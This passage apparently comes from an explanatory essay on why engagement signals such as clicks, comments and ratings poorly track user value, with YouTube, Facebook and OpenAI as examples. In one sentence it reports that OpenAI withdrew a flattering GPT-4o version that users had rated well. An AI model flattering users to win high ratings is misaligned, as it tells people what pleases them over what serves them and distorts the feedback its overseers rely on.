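The failures at YouTube and OpenAI look mainly like errors of inference, although most of the companies involved earn more when people stay longer. YouTube would probably have made the same mistake if it had no interest in money, because a click on a misleading thumbnail is weak evidence of satisfaction whatever the company's motive. It also accepted the loss of a fifth of its views to correct the error. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want popular answers, but it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o even though users had rated it well.

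Facebook at first treated a comment as a sign of a meaningful conversation, which was a poor inference but a convenient one for a company worried about falling comments. By 2020 its researchers had identified the mistake and tested a partial remedy. The remaining obstacle was that the remedy might reduce engagement. Better inference could not have solved that problem, because the company already knew the measure was misleading and chose to protect it.

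Logged acceptance tracked value best when people could soon tell whether what they accepted was good, and when they lost little by rejecting it. A programmer, for example, sees within minutes whether most suggestions work. It tracked value worst when one action could express opposite feelings, as with comments, or when the harm came after the rating, as with the imaginary hotel booking. Most posts on a feed are somewhere in between. Mina quickly finds out whether a recipe is appealing, but she may take months to notice that she reads too much gossip.

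The published successes are weaker evidence of the companies' aims than they seem, because what benefited users also happened to benefit the companies. Facebook's survey model raised ratings and engagement by about 5% each, so the company had no reason to hesitate. A harder test would be a change that users rated more highly but that led them to use the service less. YouTube's switch to watch time comes closest because it lost the company clicks, but it also provided a measure that suited advertisers well.
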